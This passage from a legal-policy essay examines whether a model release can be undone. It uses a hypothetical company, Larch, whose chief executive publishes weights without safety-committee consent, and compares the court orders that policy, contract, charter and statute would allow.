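Outputs can also outlast the model that produced them. In March 2023, researchers at Stanford trained a version of LLaMA on 52,000 examples generated with an OpenAI model, text-davinci-003. OpenAI retired that model in January 2024, but the examples, and models trained on them, stayed in circulation. An authority can sometimes order a company to destroy such a model. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission required the photo app Everalbum to delete facial recognition models trained on users' photos without proper consent. Such an order would not work against thousands of anonymous developers.

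Some effects of a release cannot be undone. If a model helps someone find a flaw in a hospital's network, that person will still know about it after the model is taken offline, and the hospital will have to repair its network.

### One release under four rules

Suppose Larch's chief executive releases a model without asking the safety committee, and the committee never consents.

- On day 0, Larch opens access to the model on its own servers. Within a week, 3,000 businesses are using it, and two hospital groups have installed it in their own cloud accounts.
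- On day 5, somebody sues and asks for an injunction. The judge sets a hearing for day 20.
- On day 10, Larch publishes the weights under a licence that lets anyone use them.
- By day 20, people have downloaded the weights 40,000 times, and a start-up has trained a smaller model on the original model's outputs.

The result of the hearing depends on where Larch's approval rule appears. The hypothetical statute in the last row requires the committee's consent, lets the state seek orders against anyone who hosts or distributes an unapproved model, and protects customers who did not know consent was missing.

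| Source of the rule | Who sues | What the court could order on day 20 | What would remain in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published policy | A state attorney general | A correction of the misleading promise, and a penalty | Almost certainly everything |
| Contract | Larch's nonprofit parent, as the other party | No access on Larch's servers until the committee consents, and removal of the weights from Larch's website | The hospitals' installations, downloaded weights, outputs and the start-up's model |
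| Charter clause | A stockholder | The same, and a ruling that sets aside the release decision | The same |
| Statute | A state attorney general | The same, and removal by cloud providers, download sites and, after a transition, the hospitals | Private and foreign copies, outputs, and perhaps the start-up's model |

Under the policy, the attorney general would argue that Larch had misled the public by promising a review that did not take place. A bold judge might stop sales until Larch carried out the review, but an order to correct the statement would deal with the deception more directly. If a customer or an advocacy group sued instead, it would first have to show that it had lost money because of the promise.

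The contract gives the parent a much better case. The committee's minutes would show that it never consented, so the judge could order Larch to switch off its servers on undisputed facts. Larch would reply that the order was pointless because anyone could now run the published weights elsewhere. But Larch created that situation after the parent had sued, and a judge might refuse to let it benefit. The order would also have a practical effect, because most of the 3,000 businesses use Larch's servers and many would struggle to run the model themselves.

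More people could enforce the charter clause than the contract, though enforcing it would not recover any more copies. Larch's parent could waive its contractual right in exchange for money or a better relationship with management, but it could not waive the charter clause for every other stockholder. The ruling might also help stockholders who later sued the chief executive for the company's losses. The hospitals would probably keep their contracts, because they had no reason to doubt the chief executive's authority.

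The invented statute goes furthest because it applies directly to companies that had no part in Larch's decision. A download site with an office in the United States would have to remove the weights, and the hospitals would have to replace the model by a deadline. Larch might argue that a ban on publishing weights restricts free speech, and American courts have not settled how far the protection of free speech extends to weights. Even if the state won, somebody in another country could keep running the model.

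In all four versions, most of the permanent loss of control happened between the lawsuit on day 5 and the publication of the weights on day 10. The parent could have asked the court for a temporary restraining order, a short injunction that preserves the situation until the hearing. Courts can grant one within days and require less proof than for a longer order. If an order had barred Larch from publishing the weights by day 9, the judge could have ended nearly all use of the model on day 20 by having Larch's servers switched off and dealing with two hospital groups.

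A narrow request would also have been cheaper. Private plaintiffs usually have to provide security for the defendant's losses in case the order is wrong. If Larch earns $2 million a day from the model, stopping all sales from day 5 to day 20 could require security of $30 million. Forbidding only the publication of the weights would cost Larch far less, because it gives them away. The parent could then leave the argument about the hosted model for the hearing. If Larch had published the weights despite the order, the court could have fined the company and jailed the executives responsible, but it could not have retrieved the copies.
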